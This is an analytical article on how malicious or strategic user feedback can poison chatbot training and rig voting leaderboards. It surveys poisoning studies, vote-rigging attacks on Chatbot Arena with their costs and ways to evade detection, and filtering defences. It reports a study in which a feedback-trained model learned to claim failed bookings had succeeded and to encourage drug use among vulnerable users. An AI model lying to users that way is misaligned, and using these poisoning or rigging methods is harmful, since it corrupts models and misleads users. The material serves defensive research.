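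When the researchers picked answers that were likely to get any reply, the share of controversial answers rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly ones rose from 9% to 12.5%. Insults can prompt people to reply. Picking answers that were likely to get a joyful reply reduced the share of controversial answers to 8.5% and unfriendly ones to 6%. A language model labelled the answers, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

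A developer who counts replies as approval would thus reward the bot for a quarrel, whether with a troll or with an honest user who objected angrily. Joy in the reply is a better signal on average, but a troll who gets the bot to produce a slur may also reply cheerfully.

### Praise and complaints in later chat logs

Liu and colleagues' study of logs from more capable chatbots adds some evidence on praise for jailbroken answers. The logs came from two collections. People contributed conversations to WildChat in return for free access to OpenAI's GPT models, while LMSYS came from the site where people test and compare models. In both collections, the prompts that came before praise were slightly more toxic, according to automatic scores for 6,000 user messages. The study also reproduces a real conversation in which a user praises the model for an answer obtained by a jailbreak.

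This shows that such praise exists, but the researchers do not count how often it happens. They also used an automatic detector to find the praise, and in the conversations they had labelled fully by hand, only about 26% of the messages it marked as praise were praise. If the detector did equally badly on the larger sample, most of the "praised" prompts had received no praise, and the measured difference in toxicity could be quite inaccurate.

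Liu and colleagues found little sign that users who wanted forbidden answers punished refusals. Refusals made up less than 3% of the models' responses, and they were about as common among the responses that users criticised as among random ones. Most complaints were about ordinary bad answers.

The amount of bad-faith feedback also seems to depend on whom a system attracts and what they come to do, as Meta's trial with advertisements suggested. On LMSYS, which had many jailbreak attempts, the prompts that preceded praise were of lower quality than random prompts. On WildChat, where people mostly wanted help with daily tasks, such prompts were of slightly higher quality than random ones.

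The researchers trained two small models to favour praised answers and avoid criticised ones, with mixed results. With feedback from LMSYS, a model called Vicuna did not improve on a test of short questions and dropped from 26.0 to 21.3 on a harder test based on real requests. A weaker model, Mistral, improved on the short questions. Vicuna may have declined partly because the training rewarded jailbreaks or because the detector made errors, but the experiment cannot separate these causes.

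In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute the idea that such feedback is too noisy to be useful. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had models revise the answers with and without seeing the complaint. A small model fixed the problem in 53% of cases when it saw the complaint and in 26% when it did not. For a larger model, the figures were 89% and 70%.

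They then asked another language model to compare the two revisions. When only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, this judge chose it 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the small one. These numbers are approximate, because human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic test of whether a problem in a real conversation had been fixed. But the judge also made many mistakes in a second experiment, where the researchers planted the errors themselves and the test was much more reliable.

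This is a problem for filters like Meta's, which drop users who often disagree with a model. A user with knowledge the model lacks will disagree with it on the questions where a correction would be most valuable. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out praise and did not test false complaints, and a model that follows a true correction it could not have found by itself may well follow a false one too.

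Before they could begin, the researchers also had a model discard complaints that shouldn't apply to everyone asking the same question. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe and then said that it should be vegan. The complaint is sincere, but not everyone who asks for pasta should get a vegan recipe. The model kept only 47.9% of the complaints, and a human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. If a developer treated the discarded complaints as judgments of the answer in general, many honest users would look unreliable.

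## How one user's votes can change a model for everyone

People commonly give two reasons for thinking that a single hostile voter can do little harm. A developer trains on feedback from many people, so the good votes should outweigh a few bad ones. A voter can also rate only what the model itself wrote, which should make it hard to teach the model anything new.

In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025, revised 2026), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues at MIT and IBM tested both claims. They also questioned a third belief, that preference tuning changes a model's tone and style but not what it treats as fact.

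### What the attacker controls

The attacker in this study has an ordinary account. He chooses his prompts and votes, but the model writes every answer, and he cannot see or edit the training data.

A user who wants to plant a false claim first needs the model to state it some of the time. This is not difficult, because chatbots will often write a sentence when a request calls for it, whether or not it is true. The user then upvotes the false answer when it appears and downvotes the true one. Tay's users also got it to repeat their words, but there is no good evidence that this changed Tay. When a model is trained on user votes, an upvote turns the repeated words into a training example.

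The attacker hopes the effect will carry over from these contrived conversations to ordinary ones, in which somebody simply asks about the subject. Hillel and colleagues simulated the attack rather than trying it on a live chatbot. They first checked separately whether models would produce the false answers. GPT-5 did so in 43% of attempts, and two much smaller models did so in 47% and 68%. Then they used a script to assemble the poisoned conversations and votes, and mixed these with a public collection of rated answers that stood in for everyone else's feedback.

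### How a vote changes the weights

Most of the experiments used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a form of preference tuning that learns from single votes and therefore suits a thumbs-up button. Let p be a prompt, a an answer to it, and v the vote, which is +1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down. The probability that the model now in training gives answer a to prompt p is π(a | p), and π₀(a | p) is the same probability before this round of training began. Their ratio measures how far training has moved the answer:

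r(p, a) = log [ π(a | p) / π₀(a | p) ]

This is zero if the answer is as likely as before, positive if it has become likelier and negative if it has become rarer. Doubling an answer's probability gives r = 0.69. KTO adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the votes:

1 − σ( v · β · [ r(p, a) − z(p) ] )

The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is 0.5. The term z(p), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of r over the answers the model would now give to p. It measures how far the model's answers to that prompt have drifted overall. The constant β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how soon further change stops helping. A larger β keeps the model closer to its old behaviour.

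The loss falls as an answer with a thumbs up becomes more likely, or as one with a thumbs down becomes less likely. For a thumbs up, if z(p) stays near zero, doubling the answer's probability lowers the loss from 0.5 to about 0.48, and making it a hundred times as likely lowers it to about 0.39.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that trains on pairs without a separate reward model, needs a preferred answer a⁺ and a rejected answer a⁻ to the same prompt. Its loss for each pair is:

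−log σ( β · [ r(p, a⁺) − r(p, a⁻) ] )

Only the gap in likelihood between the two answers matters here. Training can widen it by making the preferred answer more likely, or by making the rejected one less likely without changing the likelihood of the preferred one. In the second case, a false claim could be the preferred answer and still almost never appear in a conversation.

Neither formula has a term for who cast the vote. Unless the developer adds a trust score or a cap on each user's effect, a hundred votes from one account have the same effect as one vote from each of a hundred people.

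### Why the good votes may not cancel the bad ones

Each training example shifts the model's weights slightly in some direction. If a hundred examples favour the same false claim, their shifts point roughly the same way and add up. Most of the other examples concern unrelated things, such as recipes, essays and holiday plans, so they have little effect on whether the model learns the claim.

A simplified calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a model has a million weights and every push has a length of 1. A hundred identical pushes move the weights 100 units towards the false claim. Ten thousand pushes in random directions would typically move them only about 0.1 units towards or away from it. Real feedback is not random, and each push depends on those before it, so the true ratio would be different. Hillel and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis and did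 not measure the directions of the pushes.

If many honest users ask about an attacker's claim and press thumbs down when the model repeats it, their votes can cancel the attacker's. The most vulnerable subjects are therefore probably those that few people ask about, such as a new product or a local politician.

The argument also assumes that the developer trains on every vote. If the developer draws a fixed number of votes from a growing pool, each additional honest vote makes a poisoned one less likely to be used in training.

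### What the votes changed

The researchers used two open models with seven billion weights each, Zephyr and Qwen 2.5, but report mainly on Zephyr. The results given here are from training with KTO. In the multiple-choice tests, the model chose between a false option and a sound one.

| What the attacker promoted | Test | Poisoned and ordinary examples | How often the model gave or chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
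| An invented animal | Multiple choice | 200 and 1,800 | 51–65%, up from 5% |
| False financial news | Multiple choice | 200 and 1,800 | 81%, up from 34% |
| False financial news | Multiple choice | 100 and 10,000 | 73%, up from 34% |
| Insecure code | Multiple choice | 200 and 1,800 | 53% |
| Insecure code | Open answer | 200 and 1,800 | 60% |
| Invented facts | Open answer | 5,000 and 5,000 | 16% |

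The argument that ordinary feedback will dilute one user's poisoned votes is weak here. One person could cast a hundred votes in a few days, and poisoned examples still affected the model when ordinary ones outnumbered them a hundred to one.

On a multiple-choice question with two options, guessing would produce the false one half the time. After the weaker version of the attack, the model chose the false option 51% of the time, so it had lost its preference for the truth without gaining one for the invented animal. After the stronger version, it chose the false option 65% of the time, which does show a preference for the invented animal. Zephyr was also unsure about the financial news before the attack, when it chose the false headline in a third of the trials.

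When the researchers asked open questions, the false facts mostly disappeared. Zephyr gave its usual answers after training on datasets of up to 5,000 examples, with up to 40% poisoned. False claims appeared in 16% of answers only when half of a 10,000-example dataset was poisoned, and the researchers call that experiment preliminary. They expect more poisoned feedback to raise that figure, which is possible, but 5,000 votes is already a lot for one person. Differences in training may explain part of the gap between the two kinds of test, because the researchers used smaller steps and three passes through the data for the open questions.

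The result was different for insecure code. In 60% of open coding tasks, the model switched off the check that confirms a website's identity, which would let someone intercept the data. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour one of its existing habits over another than to make it accept a new fact. This result worries me more than the invented animal does, because the code still runs and a programmer may not notice the fault.

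The researchers also wrote false answers directly into the training data, as an insider could. Zephyr then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of open answers, so preference tuning can change what a model states as fact. The comparison also partly supports the second reason for confidence. Having to work through prompts and votes limits an attacker, at least when he wants the model to give an invented fact in an open answer.

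The effects were far smaller under DPO. The researchers report 5% for open answers and 11% for multiple choice, though they don't make clear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase. They call this comparable to KTO, which is hard to accept given KTO's 51–65%. The smaller effect does fit a finding in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026). With 10% of the pairs poisoned, the models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of those pairs but only sometimes gave such answers to new prompts, possibly because DPO rewards only the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. But DPO is not a dependable defence. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), poisoning 8% of the pairs led a small model that answers questions about images to give the attacker's answer about 80% of the time on one task.

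No other group appears to have repeated the *LLM Hypnosis* experiment itself.

### Attackers with more power

In most earlier studies, the attacker had more control over the data. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers a dishonest annotator who adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. The annotator's aim is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains the secret word.

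Researchers altered a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. Poisoning 212 of them, or 0.5%, cut the reward model's accuracy on prompts containing a secret word from 73% to about 43%. The finished chatbot was harder to corrupt, and reliably obeyed harmful requests containing the word only when about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 comparisons, was poisoned. The attacker never rates the chatbot's answers while it is being trained, because the reward model does that.

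In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) let the attacker write the answers as well. The attacker supplied 1% to 5% of the comparisons, aiming to make the model praise or criticise a target such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees. The chatbot then wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the chosen answers. After three rounds, the attack had worked for 18 of 24 combinations of target and opinion. In some cases the chatbot praised the target in at least 95% of its answers, even to unrelated prompts, which a developer would surely notice.

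Someone who can only vote has less influence. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably succeed only if the chatbot already mentioned the target in the desired way in more than about 5% of its answers. Otherwise the reward model would have too few such answers to pick. They inferred this from a pattern across their experiments and did not test it directly, but it supports the idea that a voter depends on what the model already says.

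Models also differ widely in how susceptible they are to poisoning. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks meant to make 22 models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever a prompt ended with a certain everyday question. The models were trained with DPO on preference pairs, 3% of which were poisoned. On average, the attack raised the rate of mentions by less than one percentage point in one model and by 82 points in another. Larger models were not consistently safer. Results from one or two models, like those of Hillel and colleagues, are therefore a poor guide to any particular chatbot.

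### Number or share

Popularity protects a chatbot well if the effect of poisoned feedback depends on its share of all feedback, because an attacker would need more votes as the number of users grew. It offers much less protection if the effect depends on the absolute number of poisoned votes.

The best evidence that the absolute number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their share of the data, comes from other stages of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250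 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training text.

They found the same pattern when they trained a finished chatbot on example answers. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. However, they did not test preference tuning, and their attacker wrote the answers rather than voting on them. A trigger phrase is also an easy case for an attacker, because clean text hardly ever contains the phrase, so training on that text does little to remove the behaviour.

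Rando and Tramèr reached the opposite view, that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than their number. They found that training twice on data with 3% poisoned prompts produced a weaker backdoor than training once on data with 5%, even though the first method used more poisoned prompts in total. But repeating the same 1,300 or so prompts is not the same as using 2,600 different ones. They also kept the size of the dataset fixed, so their main experiments cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned prompts from the effect of their share. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that misleading this kind of training may require a large set of poisoned preferences.

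The experiment with financial news is the most direct test of whether the effect of votes depends on their absolute number or their share of the training data. Its results suggest that the absolute number matters more, but it tested this with at most 10,000 ordinary examples. Meta's BlenderBot 3 collected more than 15 times as much feedback in 2022. It is unknown whether a hundred votes would still matter among millions.

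### What this means for a commercial chatbot

Applying KTO to every raw vote would be risky. But Meta and OpenAI give votes a smaller role, and attackers do not know which of their votes will pass a company's undisclosed filters.

Later training may also gradually remove a planted behavior. Souly and colleagues saw one of their backdoors weaken slowly as they continued training on clean text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines comments planted in the text a model first learns from. After a later round of training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest, still tiny by commercial standards, kept less than 15%.

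Testing before release is less reassuring. Zephyr scored about the same on a short general-knowledge test before and after the attacks, so a developer who relied on such tests would see nothing wrong unless someone also asked the model about the invented animal.

On this evidence, one person probably cannot make a large commercial chatbot state an invented fact unprompted. One person could more plausibly change a narrow behavior, especially in code and in a system that trains directly on users' reactions, such as Cursor's, though the volume of Cursor's data would help protect it. Many coordinated accounts could supply far more votes. Hillel and colleagues say they have contacted major providers about the weakness.

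### Bad behaviour towards a few users

If a few votes do change a model, the damage may not show up in average ratings, because a model can learn to behave badly only with the users who reward bad behavior.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama model with eight billion weights through repeated rounds of KTO, with other language models playing the users and supplying the ratings. In one setting, the chatbot's attempt to book a ticket failed with an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The simulated users were rewarding what pleased them at the time, not trolling, but the researchers point out that malicious users could give the same ratings deliberately.

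The researchers then had 98% of users reward sound advice in conversations resembling therapy. The other 2%, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging things like drug use. The trained model encouraged those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Other differences in the users' descriptions also worked as cues, so the effect did not depend on telling the model that the 2% were gullible.

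The KTO formula helps explain this. The prompt p includes what the model knows about the user, so the sensible users' votes apply to different prompts from the other group's. The model therefore earns the most reward by pleasing each group separately rather than compromising between them.

In a thousand such conversations, only 20 would involve vulnerable users. If all 20 received harmful advice, 98% of the answers would still be fine, and the average rating would go up. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, presumably because the test questions lacked the cues that set off the bad behaviour.

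Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harm by adding examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data. This barely worked, but it improved the test scores, which could make a developer overconfident. They also used another model to remove conversations that looked harmful. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and began talking users out of the trip.

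The users were all simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. The model also received a description of each user, while a real chatbot would have to pick up cues about the user from the conversation or its memory of earlier ones. How often real users would reward such harmful advice is unknown.

The researchers see personalisation and backdoors as closely related because both make a model's behaviour depend on who is asking. The same ability could let a chatbot give 50-word answers to the few people who want them without shortening everyone else's.

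## Coordinated voting and false accounts

A developer could weaken the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* by limiting each account to, for example, five votes per training round. An attacker who needed a hundred votes would then have to open twenty accounts or recruit nineteen other people.

Coordinated accounts add votes, and they can also make each other look reliable, because many filters judge users by how well they agree with one another. If twenty accounts always vote alike and few other people rated the same answers, the honest voter becomes the outlier. Some rating models, however, can withstand even a hostile majority.

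Spreading the votes across accounts also makes each account look ordinary. Suppose ordinary users prefer a certain model in 30% of the comparisons where it appears. An ordinary user would have about a six-in-a-million chance of voting for it ten times out of ten, so a single account that does this stands out. If ten accounts cast one of those votes each, every account has made a choice that ordinary users make 30% of the time. People who plant fake profiles on film-recommendation sites hide in the same way. They rate well-known films much as everyone does, and give top marks to the one they want to promote. When each account looks ordinary, a developer can find the campaign only by comparing accounts with each other.

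### Rigging Chatbot Arena

Companies don't publish the votes from their feedback buttons, so researchers have mostly studied coordinated voting on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a public website that ranks language models. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two models the site has picked. The visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. The site turns the votes into one score per model, using the same assumption about score differences as most reward models.

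A high rank is worth money because AI companies use it in their marketing and outsiders can bet on it. Mousterou (2025) noted that Polymarket, a betting site, was taking bets in January 2025 on which company's model would lead the ranking at the end of the month. The security company Castle points out that a trader with no connection to the company behind a model can profit from inflating the model's rank.

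The site hides the models' names so that people cannot just vote for a favourite. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested how well this works on 22 models. Models often give their names when asked, but the site discards votes from conversations in which a name appears. A simple classifier based on word counts could still recognise a chosen model from its answers with more than 95% accuracy in most cases. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, trained a classifier for the harder task of telling 25 models apart, and it was right about 79% of the time. When they fetched answers from the real site, it recognised between 22 and 30 of every 30 answers, depending on the model and the prompts.

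The 95% figure slightly overstates how well the attack would work on the site. Half the answers in the test were the target's, but on the site the target appears in only about one comparison in 65. An attacker who misjudges 5% of answers would therefore make several false identifications for each correct one.

Huang and colleagues replayed about 1.7 million real votes on their own computers and added hostile ones until the ranking changed. An attacker has to send many prompts for each useful vote, because the target model seldom appears.

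| Change in the simulated ranking | Votes for the target | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th place | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st place | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th place | 381 | 24,000 |

Min and colleagues found that an attacker can waste fewer prompts by also voting on comparisons that don't include the target model. All the scores are linked, so a vote between two other models can help the target, for example by lowering the score of the rival just above it. With 20,000 rigged votes, the target rose about four places on average when the attacker used only comparisons that included it, and about ten when the attacker used every comparison. They also say that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a ranking, though most of their figures are for 20,000 votes. In a more realistic simulation, with 25 models and imperfect identification, the average gain was three to five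 places.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, repeated the exercise on a public set of about 100,000 votes. Fewer than 2,000 extra votes could raise many models by two or three places, and 10,000 raised one model by 20 places. They found that the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so a gain of two or three places might take 100,000 votes there.

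Popularity protects a ranking better than it seems to protect a model from a planted falsehood, because every honest vote on Arena bears on which model is better and so counteracts the rigged votes. The protection is weak where two models are nearly tied, which is why 322 votes among 1.7 million could swap fourth and fifth place. New models are also vulnerable. According to its September 2025 policy, LMArena may list a model after 1,000 votes, and it shows models with uncertain scores more often, so an attacker needs fewer prompts to encounter them.

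A ranking can be fragile even without an attack. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang et al., 2026), researchers at MIT and IBM looked for votes whose removal would change the leader. Removing two of 57,477 votes was enough, as The Decoder reports in *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. In both votes, the leading model had lost to one ranked below 40th, and a language model used as a judge rated both choices atypical. The votes could have come from a troll, a careless visitor, or someone who honestly preferred the weaker model's answer. A filter that removed them as suspicious would have changed the leader based on a guess about who cast them.

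### What the operators said

Both groups warned the site's operators in August and September 2024, before publishing. The operators replied in a note printed with Huang and colleagues' paper that they were "not aware of any attempts to adversarially manipulate the existing leaderboard". They already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and some detection of malicious users, and were adding logins and CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to block bots.

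At least one person has claimed in an online forum to have rigged the votes and won money by betting on the result. The operators disputed the claim but did not publish the data that would settle the matter. The post was removed, reportedly at their request.

By 2026, researchers were still testing attacks only on old votes. *InterPol* (2026) used about 140,000 of them to study how better identification of models would help an attacker, and Fleisig and colleagues avoided the live rankings for ethical reasons. Their results show how rigged votes could change the scores if they were accepted, but not how many would be accepted. In an interview summarised in TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*, Arena's founders argued that their leaderboard is harder to game than a fixed set of test questions. That is probably true, because a developer can train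 a model on fixed questions, but it doesn't address the papers' findings on rigged votes.

### How far this resembles a feedback button

Someone who presses thumbs up in ChatGPT or Claude knows which company's model wrote the answer, so an attacker can skip the hardest step in the Arena attack, which is identifying the model. In most other ways, a private feedback button is harder to attack. Arena's ranking shows attackers whether their votes are working and how ordinary people vote, but a company that keeps its votes private reveals neither. The company may also know each account's age, purchases and usual activity.

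A rigged ranking misleads readers until someone corrects it, while a poisoned training set changes what a model does. Manipulating a ranking could also affect training, because LMArena gives developers the conversations from its tests of their unreleased models to help them improve those models. It is unclear from LMArena's policy whether it shares the votes as well.

### What each defence costs

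Huang and colleagues reduce the price of an attack to a formula:

cost = ⌈N / m⌉ · a + N · b + d

N is the number of actions the attacker needs and m is the number the site allows per account, so the attacker needs ⌈N / m⌉ accounts, which is N / m rounded up. Each account costs a, each action costs b, and d is the one-off cost of learning to recognise the model, estimated at about $440. If the site has no defences, one account is enough, actions are almost free, and the whole attack costs little more than $440.

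If each account were limited to 100 actions, the attacker in the table who sent 206,000 prompts would need 2,060 accounts. At a hypothetical price of one dollar per account, that would add $2,060. Requiring a phone number raises the price of each account, and a CAPTCHA raises the price of each action. The site could also ignore votes on previously used prompts. The researchers estimate that preparing a new prompt costs an attacker about $2.20. At that rate, the 3,127 votes that took a model from fifth to first would cost about $6,900, or $450,000 if every prompt sent had to be new. A company that wanted the top rank for its marketing might be willing to pay the lower amount.

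Login requirements and limits on actions also burden honest users. Most people already have a phone number or an email address, but some will leave if they must log in, and others may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. Huang and colleagues suggest setting the limit on actions according to normal use, for instance at the median. A limit at the median would restrict about half of honest users, including those who use the product most.

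### Looking for unusual voters

Developers can also look at the votes themselves. In the test that Huang and colleagues propose, the site first estimates from past data how likely an ordinary user would be to cast each of an account's votes. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the account's score is:

T = −2 · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Unlikely votes raise T. The site then simulates many ordinary users and flags the account if fewer than 1% of them score as high.

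At that threshold the test flags about 1% of ordinary users by design. Suppose a million people vote and 1,000 of them belong to a campaign. Even if the test caught the whole campaign, it would also flag 9,990 ordinary users, so about 91% of the flagged accounts would be honest. People with unusual tastes would be flagged more often than average, because the test measures how unusual a voter is. The estimate of normal voting also goes out of date. If visitors have grown pickier over the years, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues, a test built on old votes will flag more and more of them.

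The test caught attackers who voted at random when their target was absent, but it failed against those who copied the public ranking in those votes and so looked ordinary. Min and colleagues similarly found that when an attacker cast about 20% normal votes, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. Huang and colleagues then tried publishing a slightly false ranking so that they could detect anyone who copied it. More noise caught more attackers, but it also gave honest readers a less accurate ranking. A private feedback button provides this protection without making a ranking less accurate, because attackers have no public ranking to copy.

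Min and colleagues tried two other defences. One suspended accounts that repeatedly abstained or voted for a tie, as an attacker does while waiting for one particular model to appear. Suspending an account after 100 identical choices in a row removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack, but a slightly more careful attacker could vary the choices. The rule could also suspend honest people, because visitors usually leave without voting. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports just over 3 million votes from tens of millions of comparisons.

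The other defence discarded any vote against a favourite that had more than a 70% chance of winning, regardless of who cast it. The best attacks still gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the most lenient version of the rule. The rule also distorts the results of honest voting. When a favourite should win 75% of the time, the filter deletes the quarter of sincere votes that go to its opponent, so the favourite appears never to lose.

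Apart from the votes, developers can look at when they arrive and where they come from. Each of these signs has an innocent explanation.

| Sign of a campaign | What hiding it costs the attacker | Honest users who show it |
|---|---|---|
| A burst of votes | Time, because the votes must arrive slowly | People reacting to an update or a news story |
| A shared network or device | Money for separate connections | Students, families and office staff |
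| Near-identical votes | Effect, because some votes go on cover | People with the same complaint or the same rare taste |
| New accounts | Money or months of waiting | Newcomers after a launch |

Several signs of coordination together are stronger evidence than one, but only if they are independent. For example, a news story alone can cause a burst of near-identical votes from new accounts.

Recruiting real people avoids most of the traces that false accounts leave, because real people have their own devices, old accounts and ordinary histories. Huang and colleagues concede that it would be almost impossible to stop a rich attacker who hired enough of them. But such a campaign costs more, and involving more people makes it more likely that someone will reveal it.

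### Review bombs on Steam

Valve, which runs the computer-game shop Steam, has faced campaigns like this for years. According to GameRevolution, it defines a review bomb as many reviews posted in a short time to lower a game's score. The reviewers' grievance may have little to do with the game. PC Gamer's *Valve aims to combat Steam review bombing with new 'histogram' charts* describes players who review-bombed Dota 2 because Valve would not make Half-Life 3, a different game.

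Valve at first added charts of reviews over time, without removing any reviews, so that buyers could see a sudden spike and judge it for themselves. TechRaptor's *Valve Updates Steam Review Policy to Defuse Review Bombing* (2019) reports that Valve went further in March 2019. Software now flags unusual activity, and a team at Valve decides whether the reviewers are making legitimate criticisms or complaining about something that would not matter to a buyer. If the team finds the complaint off-topic, Valve leaves the reviews from that period out of the game's score.

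When Valve excludes the reviews posted during a review bomb from a game's score, it also excludes honest reviews posted on the same days. In PC Gamer's *Valve takes steps against Steam review bombs*, the company explains that its staff can work out what lies behind a review bomb but cannot read every review. Buyers can choose to include the excluded reviews in the scores they see. According to Valve's *Steamworks Documentation*, a single off-topic review becomes less visible but still counts toward the score.

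In a thesis on Steam, Ribeiro trained a program to recognise review bombs from their timing, their text and the reviewers' behaviour. It reached an F1 score of 0.67, which a program would get if, for example, a third of its alarms were false and it missed a third of the bombs. The most useful clues included changes in the text and pace of reviews and the concentration of negative ones. A thumbs-down vote often comes with no text, so a chatbot's developer may have less evidence. Ribeiro also found political and cultural grievances disguised as demands for refunds and accusations of fraud, so even text can mislead.

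### When the surge is sincere

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users who preferred the older model protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI has not published the feedback votes from that week, so outsiders can't tell whether users also protested through the buttons.

Suppose an update makes a chatbot's answers much shorter, and thumbs-down votes rise from 2,000 a day to 12,000. Most of the extra votes come from first-time voters who learned where the button is from a popular post. Many paste the same sentence into the comment box, and some vote from the same offices and universities. A system that checked for bursts, copied text, shared networks and accounts without a voting history would flag these votes for all four reasons, although no one has opened a false account.

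If the developer dropped the whole period, as Valve does, it would lose the 2,000 ordinary complaints along with the protest. If it down-weighted only the first-time voters, it would discount people who had been content until the update, and whose votes may be the best evidence that the update was a mistake.

The protest probably also mixes good-faith feedback with strategic voting. Some users press thumbs down because they find an answer too short. Others press it under every answer, including good ones, because they want the old model back. Their anger is real, but they are voting to influence the developer rather than to rate the answer. A reward model trained on those votes would learn to give correct answers low scores.

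A developer could separate votes against the short answers from votes against everything by secretly giving some of the protesters answers from the old model. People who object to the short answers should then complain less. People who vote down everything will vote down the old answers too, and the developer can leave their votes out of training while still treating the protest as a reason to reconsider the update. The test would not distinguish an angry customer from a troll, since both may reject everything, but that distinction matters less for training than whether the vote depends on the answer. The developer would also have to keep the old model running and experiment on people who are already annoyed.

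A campaign can consist entirely of sincere votes. Fleisig and colleagues simulated supporters who chose prompts that suited their model and then voted for whichever answer was better. Adding Hungarian prompts raised one model from 33rd place to 18th. They know of no leaderboard that defends against this, and a filter that examines each vote would not detect it. A few thousand Hungarian speakers who discovered the site in the same week would have the same effect without coordinating.

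Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts, for instance by language, and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of Hungarian prompts can't dominate the result. But if Hungarian counts as much as English and has far fewer voters, someone could rig the result with far fewer accounts by voting on Hungarian prompts.

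## Scoring messages and users for trustworthiness

Meta cleaned BlenderBot 3's votes by dropping users who disagreed too often with a model trained on other votes. The method comes from *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the most direct published test of troll filtering for chatbots. Ju and colleagues compared the method with several others using simulated trolls. Because they created the false labels themselves, they could check exactly which ones each filter caught.

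### A benchmark with invented trolls

The benchmark, SafetyMix, trains a classifier to label messages as safe or unsafe. The training data is 200 messages labeled by about twenty users, roughly ten messages each. In the main setting, half the users are trolls. This task is simpler than training a chatbot on votes, but a reward model also learns to tell good text from bad from people's labels.

SafetyMix draws on a pool of 30,000 messages from an earlier project. Crowdworkers wrote half as ordinary conversation and half as difficult cases. ParlAI's *dialogue safety*, a page from Meta's software library for dialogue research, describes the earlier project as "build it, break it, fix it", in which people attacked a safety classifier and the researchers retrained it on the attacks. The difficult half therefore includes offensive messages without obvious insults or swear words.

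Only 10% of the messages in the pool are unsafe, so a program that labeled every message safe would be right 90% of the time. The published training commands load safe and unsafe messages as two separate sets, which suggests that the experiments balanced them.

Each kind of user has a rule for turning the correct label, y, into the label the user gives, y\*. The rule is a 2×2 matrix of probabilities, with a row for each correct label and a column for each label the user might give. Each row adds up to 1, so the chance of marking a safe message unsafe and the chance of marking an unsafe one safe determine the whole matrix. The experimenter sets the noise level, N.

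| User | Messages | Safe marked unsafe | Unsafe marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Troll | Ordinary | N | N |
| Master troll | Difficult | N | N |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | N/2 | N/2 |
| Safe troll | Both kinds | 0 | 1 |
| Unsafe troll | Both kinds | 1 | 0 |
| Gaslight troll | Difficult, all unsafe | (none submitted) | 1 |

The lazy troll sometimes answers at random, with "safe" and "unsafe" assumed to be equally likely in the table. This user is more like the careless voter than a saboteur. The safe troll marks every message safe, and so labels all the harmless ones correctly.

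### Checking a label against the other labels

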